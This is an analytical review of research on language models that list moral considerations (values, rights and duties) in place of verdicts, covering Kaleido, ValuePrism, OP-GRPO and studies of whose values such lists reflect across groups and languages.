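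| Prescription | To issue moral judgments is to prescribe, even if the model was built only to describe what people think. | Without a verdict, the output no longer tells anyone what to do, though the choice and ranking of items may still steer them. | Experiments measure whether readers treat the list as advice and whether it shifts their decisions. |
| Contestation | The output gives people nothing to argue with and so closes off debate. | Readers would have separate claims to accept, reject or add to. | Readers do dispute items, and any later verdict changes when they remove or add one. |
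| Accountability | Nobody answers for the judgment: not the model, and not the people whose judgments trained it. | Very little, since a list has no more of an author than a label does. | A named person or organisation answers for the output, and people affected by it can appeal. |

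## Building a model that generates considerations

Two years passed between Delphi and the first model built to list considerations, and the work in between mostly added to the label without replacing it. The Social Chemistry project had already trained language models to write rules of thumb for new situations, so one description could produce several conflicting rules. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) addressed missing context. For a situation such as lying to a friend, the system returns Delphi's label and a question, such as why the user lied. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For each question, a second model invents one answer that should strengthen the default label and one that should weaken it. Delphi then assigns probabilities to "bad", "ok" and "good" for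 each version of the situation, and the reward is the distance between the two sets of probabilities (their Jensen–Shannon divergence). If the situation is offering someone a coffee, "Who did you offer it to?" gets a high reward, because the answer could be a colleague or a toddler, and "When did you offer it?" gets a low one. On 500 test situations, crowdworkers rated more of the system's questions relevant and informative than those of competing systems. The user still gets a single label, and learns which fact matters but not which value makes it matter.

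Value Kaleidoscope, or Kaleido for short, dropped the label. Sorensen and colleagues released it in 2023 with its training set, ValuePrism.

### What goes on the list

The team settled on three kinds of consideration. Values are goods or ideals that people pursue, such as happiness or justice. Duties are obligations that hold whether or not a person wants to meet them, and breaking one can justify blame. Rights are claims that people have against others, such as a claim to education or a claim not to be harmed. The team call this a commonsense framework and don't derive it from a moral theory.

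Values, duties and rights overlap. ValuePrism contains the value of truthfulness, the duty to tell the truth and the right to truthful information, and all three could count against a white lie to a friend. A reader who tallies the items would count one reason three times. The overlap remained in Kaleido, and a later team had to clean it up.

### How GPT-4 wrote ValuePrism

The team took its situations from the 1.3 million queries that people had typed into the Delphi demo, a source with its own biases. A language model, given a few examples, removed queries that did not describe actions or had nothing to do with morality, and keyword matching removed questions. A disproportionate share of the remaining queries was toxic or sexually explicit, so the team drew 95% of the situations from the milder queries and 5% from the toxic or explicit ones. This produced 31,000 situations. Lies told to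 spare a friend's feelings formed one of the ten largest groups of similar situations, with 62 entries.

GPT-4 then wrote the considerations. Sorensen and colleagues say they chose it because checking a list is much easier than writing a complete one. Their own lists were more precise, but GPT-4's were often more comprehensive, though they call this impression anecdotal. Paying crowdworkers to write lists for 31,000 situations would have cost too much, while GPT-4 wrote them all for $1,043.80.

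The prompt defines the three kinds of consideration and asks for all the values people may hold that could be relevant, including values that oppose one another. GPT-4 had to explain each item in one to three sentences and mark its valence, meaning whether it supports the action, opposes it or could do either. It could also state that no right or no duty applied. In one dataset entry, about driving 50 mph over the speed limit to get one's wife to a hospital, GPT-4 listed eight considerations. Three support the action (the wife's well-being, her right to healthcare and the duty to protect one's family), and five oppose it (safety, respect for the law, other people's right to safety, the duty to obey the law and the duty to drive responsibly). The entry contains no verdict, and the five-to-three count doesn't amount to one because the opposing considerations overlap, with two about the law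 and three about safety.

Each situation received about seven items on average: 3.15 values, 1.58 rights and 2.31 duties. The dataset contains 218,000 items but only about 21,600 distinct labels, because the same consideration applies to many situations.

The team had three crowdworkers rate each list in a 10% sample, about 3,000 situations. All three approved 91% of the considerations and 87% of the valences. A consideration passed if it was relevant and coherent and if someone could reasonably think it, even someone the rater disagreed with. That standard is lenient, and the instructions probably made raters slightly more lenient by telling them it was fine to find no bad examples.

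The ratings are also less informative than the 91% figure suggests. Individual raters approved 97% of the considerations. If each had rejected 3% at random, all three would have approved about 91% (0.97³), the same figure the team got. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.04 for the considerations and 0.12 for the valences. Sorensen and colleagues correctly point out that kappa tends to be low when nearly all answers are the same, but the raters still rejected few items and seldom rejected the same ones.

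### One model, four tasks

The team trained their own model, Kaleido, because GPT-4 gave valences only as words, while a model they controlled could give probabilities, produce longer or shorter lists on demand and be open to inspection by other researchers. The standard version has 3 billion parameters and is built on Flan-T5, a variant of Delphi's base model T5 that Google trained further to follow instructions. The team also trained four other sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

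Kaleido learned four tasks, and a tag at the start of the input selects one of them. Sorensen and colleagues illustrate all four with the white lie.

| Task | Input | Output for "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings" |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | The situation | "Honesty", or "Friend's well-being" |
| Judge relevance | The situation and one consideration | Honesty: yes. Economic well-being: no. |
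| Judge valence | The situation and one consideration | Honesty: opposes. Friend's well-being: supports. |
| Explain | The situation and one consideration | A person who values honesty may prefer the truth even if it hurts. |

The training examples for generation, valence and explanation come from GPT-4's lists. Relevance also needed examples of irrelevant considerations, which GPT-4 had not written, so the team took considerations from other situations and labelled them irrelevant. Some of these labels are wrong, because a consideration from one situation may also apply to another. A relevance score therefore estimates how likely GPT-4 was to list the consideration for that situation, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a proxy for what people would find relevant.

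The four tasks supplied 874,000 training examples in total, and training took 19 hours on two graphics processors. On unseen situations, the model trained on all four tasks matched GPT-4's valence label 80.8% of the time, compared with 77.2% for a model trained only on valence. Crowdworkers reviewed about 700 considerations and accepted the valence given by the 11-billion-parameter version of Kaleido for 92.6% of them and its explanation for 94.8%, compared with 93.1% and 94.7% for GPT-4.

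Kaleido can mark a consideration's valence as "either" when a description leaves something open, which Delphi couldn't do. For "Leticia kisses Marco", consent is relevant but could support or oppose the kiss. If the description adds that Marco doesn't agree, consent opposes it. If it adds that he is sick, health becomes relevant and also opposes it. The explanations sometimes identify the missing fact. ValuePrism's entry on using a friend's coupon marks honesty as "either", with the explanation that it depends on whether the friend gave permission. This partly answers the context objection, though the user still has to notice the hint and type in a fuller description.

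### From a hundred candidates to a short list

A user who enters a situation wants a list of considerations, but the generation task produces only one at a time, so Sorensen and colleagues combine the tasks in a fixed procedure.

1. Kaleido generates the 100 considerations it rates most probable for the situation. For the white lie, these would include honesty and the friend's well-being.
2. Kaleido gives each candidate a relevance score, sorts the candidates from highest to lowest and drops those below a threshold. Values, rights and duties each have their own threshold. Economic well-being would go at this point if it had made the first hundred.
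3. The program works down the remaining candidates and compares each with the items it has already kept, both by shared words and by closeness of meaning. It drops any that are too similar. With honesty already on the list, a second value such as truthfulness would probably go.
4. Kaleido returns the probability that each surviving item supports the action, opposes it or could do either, and it can add an explanation. For the white lie, honesty and the friend's well-being end up on opposite sides.

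Sorensen and colleagues publish no scores for the white lie, but a diagram in Sorensen's doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), shows how the filters handle "biking to work instead of driving". The filters remove the weakest candidates, which have relevance scores of 0.10 and 0.04. They also keep only one of "contribute to a cleaner environment" and "be environmentally responsible", because the two have a similarity of 0.94. Sorensen and colleagues show a complete output for the same situation on the project's code page.

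| Consideration | Kind | Relevance | Most probable valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to be environmentally responsible | Duty | 1.00 | Supports (1.00) |
| Right to choose one's mode of transportation | Right | 1.00 | Either (0.74) |
| Environmental sustainability | Value | 0.99 | Supports (1.00) |
| Health and fitness | Value | 0.99 | Supports (1.00) |
| Right to a clean environment | Right | 0.99 | Supports (1.00) |
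| Duty to obey traffic laws | Duty | 0.99 | Either (0.86) |
| Convenience | Value | 0.98 | Opposes (0.75) |
| Duty to promote health | Duty | 0.98 | Supports (1.00) |

Five of the eight items make only two points between them, one about the environment and one about health. The duplicate filter misses this repetition because it compares values only with values, rights with rights and duties with duties. Convenience is the only consideration against cycling, and the repetition makes it look more outnumbered than it is.

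The relevance scores all lie between 0.98 and 1.00. They separate these eight items from the rejected candidates but barely rank them, and they were not designed to measure importance. A user learns that health and convenience both bear on the choice but has to decide alone how much each should count.

Kaleido's thresholds also depend on its teacher, GPT-4. The team chose the values that made the two models' lists overlap most on a held-out set of situations. Users can loosen the thresholds to get more items or tighten them to get fewer.

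### Did raters prefer Kaleido's lists to GPT-4's?

Sorensen and colleagues compared Kaleido with GPT-4 on 200 test situations. For each situation, two crowdworkers saw a list from GPT-4 and one from a version of Kaleido, without explanations or valences, and chose which they preferred overall, which had better coverage and which was more accurate. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons each system won against GPT-4.

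| System | Items per list | Overall | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, for reference | 7.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Kaleido, 11 billion parameters | 8.3 | 58.3 | 71.1 | 62.5 |
| Kaleido, 3 billion | 8.2 | 55.5 | 65.1 | 58.9 |
| The same, set to give long lists | 11.1 | 58.0 | 86.1 | 69.0 |
| The same, set to give short lists | 5.0 | 39.0 | 27.4 | 32.4 |
| The same, without the relevance filter | 11.2 | 51.9 | 81.4 | 64.3 |
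| A 3-billion model that writes the whole list at once | 6.8 | 42.5 | 37.9 | 40.0 |

The largest Kaleido won 58.3% of its comparisons overall. With 400 comparisons, chance moves this figure by about 2.5 points either way, so the lead over GPT-4 is probably real, but the gaps between the better versions of Kaleido are too small to mean much. Raters also found the choice hard, and the two people who judged the same pair of lists agreed on the overall winner only 57% of the time.

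Raters favoured longer lists. The same 3-billion-parameter model won 39.0% of comparisons with five items per list, 55.5% with eight and 58.0% with eleven. Its accuracy ratings also rose, from 32.4% to 69.0%, even though a longer list has more room for mistakes, so raters seem to have taken length as a sign of quality in general. GPT-4's lists averaged 7.0 items and the largest Kaleido's 8.3, so some of Kaleido's lead may come from length alone.

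List length doesn't fully explain the win rates. The smallest Kaleido, with 60 million parameters, averaged 8.5 items but won only 32.0% of comparisons. The relevance filter also helped, as long lists made with it won 58.0%, compared with 51.9% for lists of the same length made without it.

The last row of the table may matter most. A model of the same size, trained on the same data but writing its list in one go, lost to GPT-4. Kaleido won because it generated far more candidates than it needed and discarded most of them. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that the relevance score acts as a critic that improves the output, which seems right, but the method isn't specific to small models. They did not have GPT-4 write a hundred candidates and filter them in the same way, so the result is better evidence for the procedure than for Kaleido itself.

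### OP-GRPO: rewarding a list for its coverage

Kaleido learned to produce single considerations, and whole lists mattered only for its threshold settings. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) made the quality of the whole list the target of training. Its method, Overton Pluralistic Group Relative Policy Optimization (OP-GRPO), aims for Overton pluralism, which means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers in one response. The term comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable at a given time.

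The team started from ValuePrism and rewrote each item as a sentence that gives a perspective's name and its explanation, such as "In the perspective of Productivity, ...". This format drops the separate valence label, so a reader has to infer from the explanation whether a consideration supports or opposes an action. They then looked for overlap between values, rights and duties. A program flagged pairs of similar sentences, and a language model voted three times on whether each pair made the same point. Just over half of the situations (16,123 of 31,028) had at least one redundant perspective, and the team deleted the repeats. Among the situations left with fewer than five perspectives, the team discarded the 247 that had only one or two. For the rest, a language model wrote additional perspectives, which people reviewed and edited.

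The resulting dataset gives each situation at least five reference perspectives. Fu and colleagues call these "human reference perspectives", but GPT-4 wrote most of them and a second language model wrote the rest. The paper therefore measures coverage against a list that language models wrote and people checked.

To reward coverage, a program has to decide which reference perspectives a response contains. Fu and colleagues used a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers and measures how close two sentences are in meaning. The simplest method pairs each generated perspective with the closest reference, but it goes wrong when several generated perspectives match the same one. For the white lie, "friends should be truthful" and "honesty matters between friends" would both match the reference on honesty.

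Their alternative matches each reference with at most one partner. The program first masks words that the situation and the perspectives share, because "lie" and "friend" would make every pair look similar. It accepts a pair only if each sentence is the other's best match and their similarity is above a threshold of 0.70. It then removes both sentences and repeats the process until no valid pair remains. In a test on paraphrased perspectives, this procedure found every correct pair in 94.4% of cases after the team had trained the similarity model on their own examples. The simple method, using the similarity model before this training, did so in 72.8% of cases, and the best language model they tried as a judge did so in 81.6%.

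**Rewards.** Each response receives a coverage rate and a uniqueness rate:

coverage = matched references ÷ all references

uniqueness = distinct perspectives ÷ all perspectives in the response

A program finds the distinct perspectives by grouping sentences that are close in meaning and counting the groups. The total reward is

R = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + a format bonus of up to 0.2

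In practice, Fu and colleagues replace the first two terms with step functions. For example, coverage of at least 0.6 but below 0.8 earns 1.2 points, and coverage of 0.8 or more earns the full 1.5.

Suppose the white lie has five reference perspectives and a response offers four: honesty, truthfulness, the friend's feelings and trust. Honesty and truthfulness make the same point, so the response matches three references. Coverage of 3/5 scores 1.2 and uniqueness of 3/4 scores 0.1, for a total of 1.3 before the format bonus. If the response had replaced truthfulness with a fourth reference, coverage would have been 4/5 and uniqueness 1, for a total of 1.8.

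**Training.** The team first trained each model on 16,000 sample responses so that it learned the format, a block of separate perspectives followed by a summary in ordinary prose. Reinforcement learning on 12,000 situations came next. For each situation the model writes a group of responses, and the program compares each one with the rest of the group:

advantage = (R − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

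Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

Fu and colleagues tested the parts of this design by removing them. Without one-to-one matching, a 3-billion-parameter model's score on situations with five references fell from 54.6 to 39.4. Without the uniqueness reward, the score barely changed, but the model repeated itself more and its responses kept getting longer, because writing more raised its coverage. Making the uniqueness reward as large as the coverage reward lowered the score to 43.7, so the team kept the coverage reward five times as large.

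OP-GRPO's reward penalizes repeated perspectives but not absurd ones. A distinct but absurd perspective even raises the uniqueness rate if the response contains a repeat elsewhere. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, warn that a diverse response can still include viewpoints that the relevant population does not hold. They ask for evidence that each perspective is valid as well as evidence of coverage, but OP-GRPO's reward checks only whether the references appear.

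### The scores, and the comparison with a prompt

Fu and colleagues tested their models on 2,000 situations. A separate language model estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly each response implied the reference perspectives. The main score is the average of these estimates, so it measures coverage but is not the percentage of views covered. The second score is how often the estimate exceeds 33. The table also gives results on OP-Bench, a set of 60 questions with opinions written by people.

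| Model | Average score | Estimates above 33 | OP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters, plain request for an analysis | 16.6 | 13.9% | not tested |
| The same, asked for several perspectives | 27.2 | 31.5% | 0.326 |
| The same, after OP-GRPO | 46.7 | 78.9% | 0.359 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters, after OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 78.1% | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 39.2 | 52.4% | 0.441 |

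The 3-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 16.6 to 46.7 after training. The starting score was low partly because the plain prompt was only to analyse the topic in one paragraph, with no mention of different views. When prompted for several perspectives, the same model scored 27.2, so the training itself added about 20 points. The trained model's summaries were also short, averaging 327 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the longest prompted responses, from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, averaged 897.

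The absolute scores depend heavily on the estimator model. On situations with five references, the trained 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.6 with the standard estimator, and 43.1 and 71.6 with two others. OP-GRPO scored higher than prompting with all three, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any one score.

Someone who wants a list of considerations today would most likely ask a general model rather than a specialized one. The closest example in either paper is GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model that is no longer the company's latest. It scored 39.2, below the small trained models, and Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that current language models still struggle to produce diverse perspectives that match people's views.

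That conclusion goes further than the test allows. The prompt asked GPT-5.4 for "historical, technical, ethical, social, economic, and future-oriented viewpoints", while the references are values, rights and duties. Given that prompt, a model might respond to the white lie by discussing the history of etiquette and the future of online friendship, and it would score poorly even if the discussion were good. The trained models had learned from thousands of examples in the style of the references, which gave them a large advantage unrelated to how well they represent people's views. Delphi had a similar advantage over GPT-4 on Norm Bank.

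OP-Bench comes closer to a fair comparison because its opinions come from people and not from ValuePrism. It groups the people who answered each question by similar opinions, and a judge model rates how well a response represents each person. The score is the share of groups whose average rating is at least 4 out of 5. Fu and colleagues changed the judge's instructions so that one clear matching view was enough, because the original version favoured responses that took a single side. GPT-5.4 came first with 0.441, and the best trained model scored 0.428. With 60 questions, that difference is too small to tell us much, and neither kind of model covered half of the groups. Training did help small models here, but the 3-billion-parameter model gained only 0.033.

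The most direct experiment would be to give a current model the prompt that GPT-4 received for ValuePrism, including its definitions of values, rights and duties, and compare the result with Kaleido and an OP-GRPO model. Sorensen and colleagues published the full prompt, but neither team ran this comparison on a model from 2026. Their evidence suggests that a current general model, properly prompted, would write at least as good a list as Kaleido. Kaleido's lead over the GPT-4 of 2023 was modest, was partly due to length, and came from a procedure that anyone could apply to a stronger model.

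Kaleido also has limits that a general model doesn't share. Sorensen writes in his dissertation that ValuePrism's values are mostly labels of a few words and that many of its situations are moral dilemmas. He later worked with longer descriptions of what a person values, because a short label such as "honesty" leaves out most of what distinguishes one honest person's view from another's. A general model can take in several paragraphs about the friend, the lie and the people involved, and it can answer follow-up questions.

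Kaleido calculates a relevance score and three valence probabilities for every item, which a prompt doesn't supply. It calculates them the same way each time, and another program can sort, filter or add them up. A general model will write down a number if asked, but neither team tested whether such numbers would be as consistent or useful.

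## Checking whose values are on the list

Critics of Delphi could say whose judgments it had learned. Jiang and colleagues described Norm Bank's annotators as mostly educated, white and American, and Fraser and colleagues found a similar slant in Delphi's answers to moral questionnaires. Kaleido's considerations came from GPT-4, not from a group of annotators who could be described this way. Checking whose values the newer models reflect therefore means tracing where their considerations came from, then finding out whether people recognise their own values in them.

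### From the Delphi demo to "human reference perspectives"

ValuePrism starts from situations that people typed into the Delphi demo, in English, between 2021 and 2023. In the datasheet, Sorensen and colleagues describe these people only as volunteers who agreed to let researchers record their queries. The queries reflect what visitors to a moral AI like to try. The largest group of similar situations, with 732 entries, is about stealing bread to relieve hunger. The Delphi team's example of killing a bear has 68 entries, as many as the trolley problem, the philosophers' dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several. Dilemmas that matter greatly in some communities may be missing because nobody from those communities tried the demo.

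GPT-4 wrote the values, rights and duties between May and July 2023. From then on, people mostly checked what language models had written.

| Material | Who wrote it | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| 31,000 situations, 2021–2023 | Visitors to the Delphi demo | A language model filtered them |
| 218,000 values, rights and duties, 2023 | GPT-4 | Three crowdworkers per list, for a tenth of the situations |
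| Kaleido's own lists, 2023 | Kaleido, after training on GPT-4's lists | Crowdworkers, for 200 test situations |
| Reference perspectives for OP-GRPO, 2026 | GPT-4, plus about 4,100 from Alibaba's model Qwen3-14B | Human reviewers, for the 4,100 additions |

By the last row, the description of the data had become less accurate. Fu and colleagues call the items "human reference perspectives" and write that human annotators assessed each one, though the crowdworkers had seen only about 3,000 of the 31,000 lists. They also call the older items "original human-authored content" when explaining how reviewers edited Qwen's additions. Their ethics statement is more accurate. In it, they attribute the items to a GPT model, though they name the wrong one (GPT-4.1, which came out in 2025), and warn that the data may favour the values of majority groups.

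### What 613 Americans agreed with

Sorensen and colleagues asked people about missing considerations twice and got very different answers. In the quality check on a tenth of ValuePrism, crowdworkers could tick a box if a value, right or duty was missing and describe it. They offered a suggestion 0.35% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues conclude that people found it hard to think of anything GPT-4 had missed. But the box was optional and came after a long list of items to rate, and ticking it meant more writing.

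The other check was a survey of 613 people in the United States to find out whose values the considerations represent. The team recruited through CloudResearch, a service that can target demographic groups, and tried to reach people whom language models often treat unfairly. The sample included 115 Black, 61 Asian and 34 Hispanic participants, and 68 who were lesbian, gay, bisexual or otherwise not straight. Participants gave about 31,000 answers on 683 considerations from 100 situations, or about 45 each.

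Participants first said whether they personally agreed with each claim as it related to the action. They then saw the whole list again and could use a text box to add any opinion or perspective it had left out. On average, they agreed with 81% of the claims and reported a missing perspective 30% of the time.

Part of the jump from 0.35% to 30% comes from the wording, since the crowdworkers judged whether a list was reasonable for somebody and the survey participants judged whether it included their own view. The 30% probably overstates the real gaps, because many participants wrote only "Yes", or something like "do what is correct", which doesn't fit the format of values, rights and duties. Sorensen and colleagues treat those answers as a weakness of the format, which is fair, because a person whose moral outlook doesn't divide up this way has no obvious way to express it.

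Demographic groups did not differ significantly after the standard correction for multiple tests. The team compared answers by age, gender, race, politics, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity and education. Before correction, two of the 32 tests fell below the usual 5% threshold, about as many as would turn up by chance. Men reported more often than others that perspectives were missing (p = 0.021), and straight people reported this less often (p = 0.029).

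A null result of this kind can rule out large differences between large groups, but it can't show that the groups are the same, and it leaves a wide range of differences possible. For example, the 102 participants who called themselves liberal agreed with 82.6% of the claims, and the 45 who called themselves conservative agreed with 80.0%. Given the standard errors Sorensen and colleagues publish, the real agreement rate among liberals could plausibly be anywhere from 17 points higher than among conservatives to 11 points lower.

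The survey provides little evidence about smaller groups. Its tables list 228 Christians, 3 Hindus and 2 Muslims, and account for only 468 of the 613 participants. Of the 35 bisexual participants, 57% reported a missing perspective, compared with 29% of the 390 straight ones. The tables include so many groups that this gap could be due to chance, but it is large enough to deserve a follow-up. Every participant lived in the United States, so the survey provides no evidence about whether GPT-4's list suits people in Lagos or Jakarta.

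Averages over many claims also hide disagreements about particular ones. One situation was giving food or shelter to a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, when federal law punished people who helped escaped slaves. Sixteen of 17 liberals agreed that the duty to protect life supports doing so, but only 7 of 17 conservatives did. Eight of 9 conservatives accepted that giving people things for free may undermine personal responsibility, compared with 4 of 16 liberals. Each group accepted some claims that the other rejected, so their averages came out nearly equal. These similar averages are a mildly good sign here, because they suggest that the list includes claims that appeal to each side.

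### Agreeing with a list and writing one's own

The bigger limitation is that the survey asked participants whether they agreed with claims on a supplied list, which takes much less than holding the values those claims name. Suppose a devout participant considers the lie to a friend and reads that honesty opposes it. She agrees because she thinks the lie is wrong, but her own reason is that lying is a sin before God. The agreement rate doesn't show that this reason is missing from the list. She might add it in the text box, but only if she notices, after reading a page of sensible secular reasons, that hers is different.

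Other dataset builders have been more careful about this. Community Alignment, which gathered conversations with a language model from people in several countries, included some prompts that participants wrote themselves. According to *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another multi-country dataset, these participants were asked to raise subjects that mattered to them, such as their job, faith or family. *PLURAL* uses only these prompts when it compares its data with Community Alignment, because the ready-made ones might not contain clear signals about values. The participants chose what to talk about, though they still didn't write lists of considerations.

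For Kaleido, the equivalent would be to describe the lie, ask people what they think is relevant, and only then compare their answers with the model's list. That would cost more than the $3,563 agreement survey, mainly because someone would have to decide whether an answer such as "it's a sin" matches "honesty".

The 81% agreement is also hard to interpret for a list that is supposed to cover opposing views. High agreement may mean that the list contains what matters to readers, since the same reader can accept both honesty and the friend's feelings as good reasons. It may also mean that GPT-4 kept to considerations that hardly anyone would dispute. To tell which, we would need a sample of reasons that people gave without seeing a list.

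### The Pluralistic Moral Gap

Reddit's forum r/AmITheAsshole has a very large collection of such reasons. People describe something they did, and strangers say whether they were in the wrong and why. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compares people's verdicts and reasons with those of language models, using 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and their 684,360 direct replies.

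Models may have seen posts from the forum in training and could repeat the verdicts from memory. To reduce this risk, the team had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, retell every post without the forum's language. They then asked the same model three times whether each retelling came from the forum and kept only the 7.2% for which it never said yes. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, or 32 per dilemma on average. Each judgment includes a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable and a written reason.

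The team put each dilemma to ten language models, asking each model as many times as there were human judgments. They measured the gap as

Δ = |share of people who said "acceptable" − share of model answers that said "acceptable"|

If 16 of 32 people accept an action and a model accepts it in 26 of 32 answers, the gap is 10/32, or about 31 percentage points. The best single models had an average gap of 23 to 25 points, and a panel that mixed answers from all ten models had an average gap of 22. Asking a model to answer as a Reddit user of a given age and gender didn't help.

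The average gap between models and people matters less than how the gap varied with human agreement. Where at least 90% of people agreed, the models came close to the human split. Where people divided almost evenly, the gap grew to about 30 points for the panel and 34 for the GPT models, because the models usually settled on one verdict, most often "acceptable". Some of that gap is unavoidable, but with 32 answers per dilemma, a model that matched people perfectly would miss an even split by only about seven points through chance. Russo and colleagues point out that divided cases are the ones on which people are likely to want advice.

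They then compared the reasons. The models drew most of theirs from a short list of values, and people spread theirs much more widely.

| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Each side's ten most common values together | 81.6% | 35.2% |

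Nine of the ten most common values are the same for people and models, but the models cited these familiar values over and over. If all 60 values in the study had been mentioned equally often, any ten would make up 17% of mentions, so people's 35.2% is fairly even and the models' 81.6% is very concentrated. People mentioned inclusivity, convenience and communication noticeably more than the models did. Convenience is a reason people really use, but a model writing a respectable moral explanation may leave it out.

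The comparison's most relevant weakness here is that it relied on Kaleido to identify values. Russo and colleagues ran Kaleido on each reason, which produced 3,783 different value expressions. A program grouped similar expressions into 73 clusters, GPT-4o-mini named them, and five people revised the result into 60 values. Kaleido learned its vocabulary from GPT-4, so it labeled the values in every comment in GPT-4's terms. Russo and colleagues describe Kaleido as extensively validated, but crowdworkers had validated it on short descriptions of actions, whereas Reddit comments are often sarcastic, angry or funny.

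This could distort the result in either direction. If Kaleido had no label for an unusual reason, it would assign a common one, and people's reasons would look less varied than they are. If it misclassified jokes, it would scatter them across unrelated values, and people's reasons would look more varied. A model's tidy explanation probably resembles Kaleido's training text and so gets a predictable label. These errors can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 81.6% and 35.2%, but its exact size depends on Kaleido, which is the same kind of model as those being studied.

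Another difference is that commenters read the original posts while the models read GPT-4o-mini's retellings, which may have lost details that split opinion. The models had to give a verdict and a concise reason for it, so the study measures the values they cite by default. A model asked for every consideration relevant to a dilemma would probably name more.

The human sample is narrow too, as Russo and colleagues acknowledge. It consists of people who choose to judge strangers' conduct publicly in English on one website. Much of Norm Bank came from the same kind of Reddit post, and critics counted this against Delphi. Models that cite a narrower range of values than Reddit users would presumably look even narrower compared with a more varied population.

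### Dynamic Moral Profiling

Russo and colleagues also tried to close the gap by changing the prompt. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, gives the model a different set of priorities each time it answers.

1. The team counts how often each of the 60 values appears in people's reasons across the whole dataset. Call these frequencies G₀.
2. For each topic t, a program draws an adjusted set of frequencies, Gₜ ~ Dirichlet(αG₀). A Dirichlet distribution produces random sets of proportions that add up to one. The number α controls how closely they follow G₀, and the team set it to 10, which allows moderate differences between topics.
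3. For each human judgment on a dilemma, the program draws one profile from that topic's frequencies, such as a few values with weights that add up to one.
4. The profile goes into the prompt, and the model must judge the dilemma by those weights alone.

For a dilemma like the lie to a friend, one profile might give the most weight to honesty and another to compassion. The model's answers would then vary, as those of 32 different people would.

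The average gap fell from the panel's 22 points to 8, which Russo and colleagues report as a 64.3% improvement. That figure is about verdicts, although they sometimes describe it as better alignment with human values. The models' ten most common values fell from 81.6% of value mentions to 51.3%. Profiles built from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, such as care, loyalty and purity, did not help. To reflect how people disagree, a model apparently needs the finer detail of what they say.

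These gains should be discounted somewhat. The frequencies in step 1 come from people's reasons in the same dataset that the team used for testing, so a model that receives people's values in its prompt will naturally mention them more. The improvement in verdicts is more impressive, because a profile contains no verdicts. But on the most divided dilemmas, the reported gap fell from 31 points to 5. That looks too good to take at face value, because chance would produce a gap of seven points even with a perfect match.

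There is also a practical problem, since the variety appears only over many answers and a person usually asks once. She would get one verdict based on randomly drawn priorities, without knowing that the next person might get the opposite. Russo and colleagues recognise this and suggest putting several perspectives into a single response, as Kaleido and OP-GRPO attempt to do. Russo and colleagues' human frequencies might be more useful for checking which considerations such a response tends to leave out.

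### Other languages, other values

Reddit comments and American survey answers can't show whether models cite the right values for people elsewhere. Wu and Piper (2026) tested this in *Lessons Without Borders* using the morals people draw from stories. They took summaries of 14 novels, each from a country with a different language, and translated every summary into all 14 languages. Three people per story and language then wrote a moral in their own words, for a total of 588. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same task, with instructions to answer as a native speaker from the country in question.

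The morals the models wrote resembled those people wrote, and human raters preferred the models' versions. But these varied less from language to language and concentrated on a narrower set of widely shared values. So a model can write something that most readers like and still miss much of what those readers would have written. The same problem makes agreement rates hard to interpret.

The cultural part of this result is modest. People who shared a language wrote only slightly more similar morals than people who did not. The difference was 0.011 on a similarity scale where the average across languages was 0.42, and it was borderline statistically significant. Most of the variety was therefore between individuals, and the models lacked this individual variety too. Wu and Piper also replaced about 12% of the human answers because they looked like AI output, which could exaggerate the contrast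 between people and models. They report that the results held when they included those answers.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, looked at whether a model's moral reasons change to fit the language it is using. They gave 13 open models dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One of their four benchmarks contains judgments collected from speakers of each language. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models matched the majority judgment of English speakers best, at 0.75, compared with 0.62 for Chinese, 0.47 for Arabic and 0.32 for Hindi. Translation can't explain these differences, because nobody had translated the judgments.

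The explanations changed less than the verdicts. Farid and colleagues had another model label the ethical theory behind each explanation from their best model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common type in five of the six languages, and reasoning from duty was the most common in Hindi. They also tested whether each community's self-reported moral values predicted the models' choices. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, no value was a significant predictor, and caring for others, often thought to be a near-universal concern, was not significant in any language. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so stronger commercial models might do better.

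Other work confirms that language affects the reasons. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave 13 models dilemmas in English or Chinese and separately told them which language to reason in. The reasoning language accounted for about twice as much of the variation in judgments as the language of the dilemma. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, let models choose from 37 moral theories and reasoning strategies, and one model chose different ones for the same situation in English and in Korean. This is weak evidence, because it is a single example and the researchers wrote the list of options, but it also suggests that language affects the reasons.

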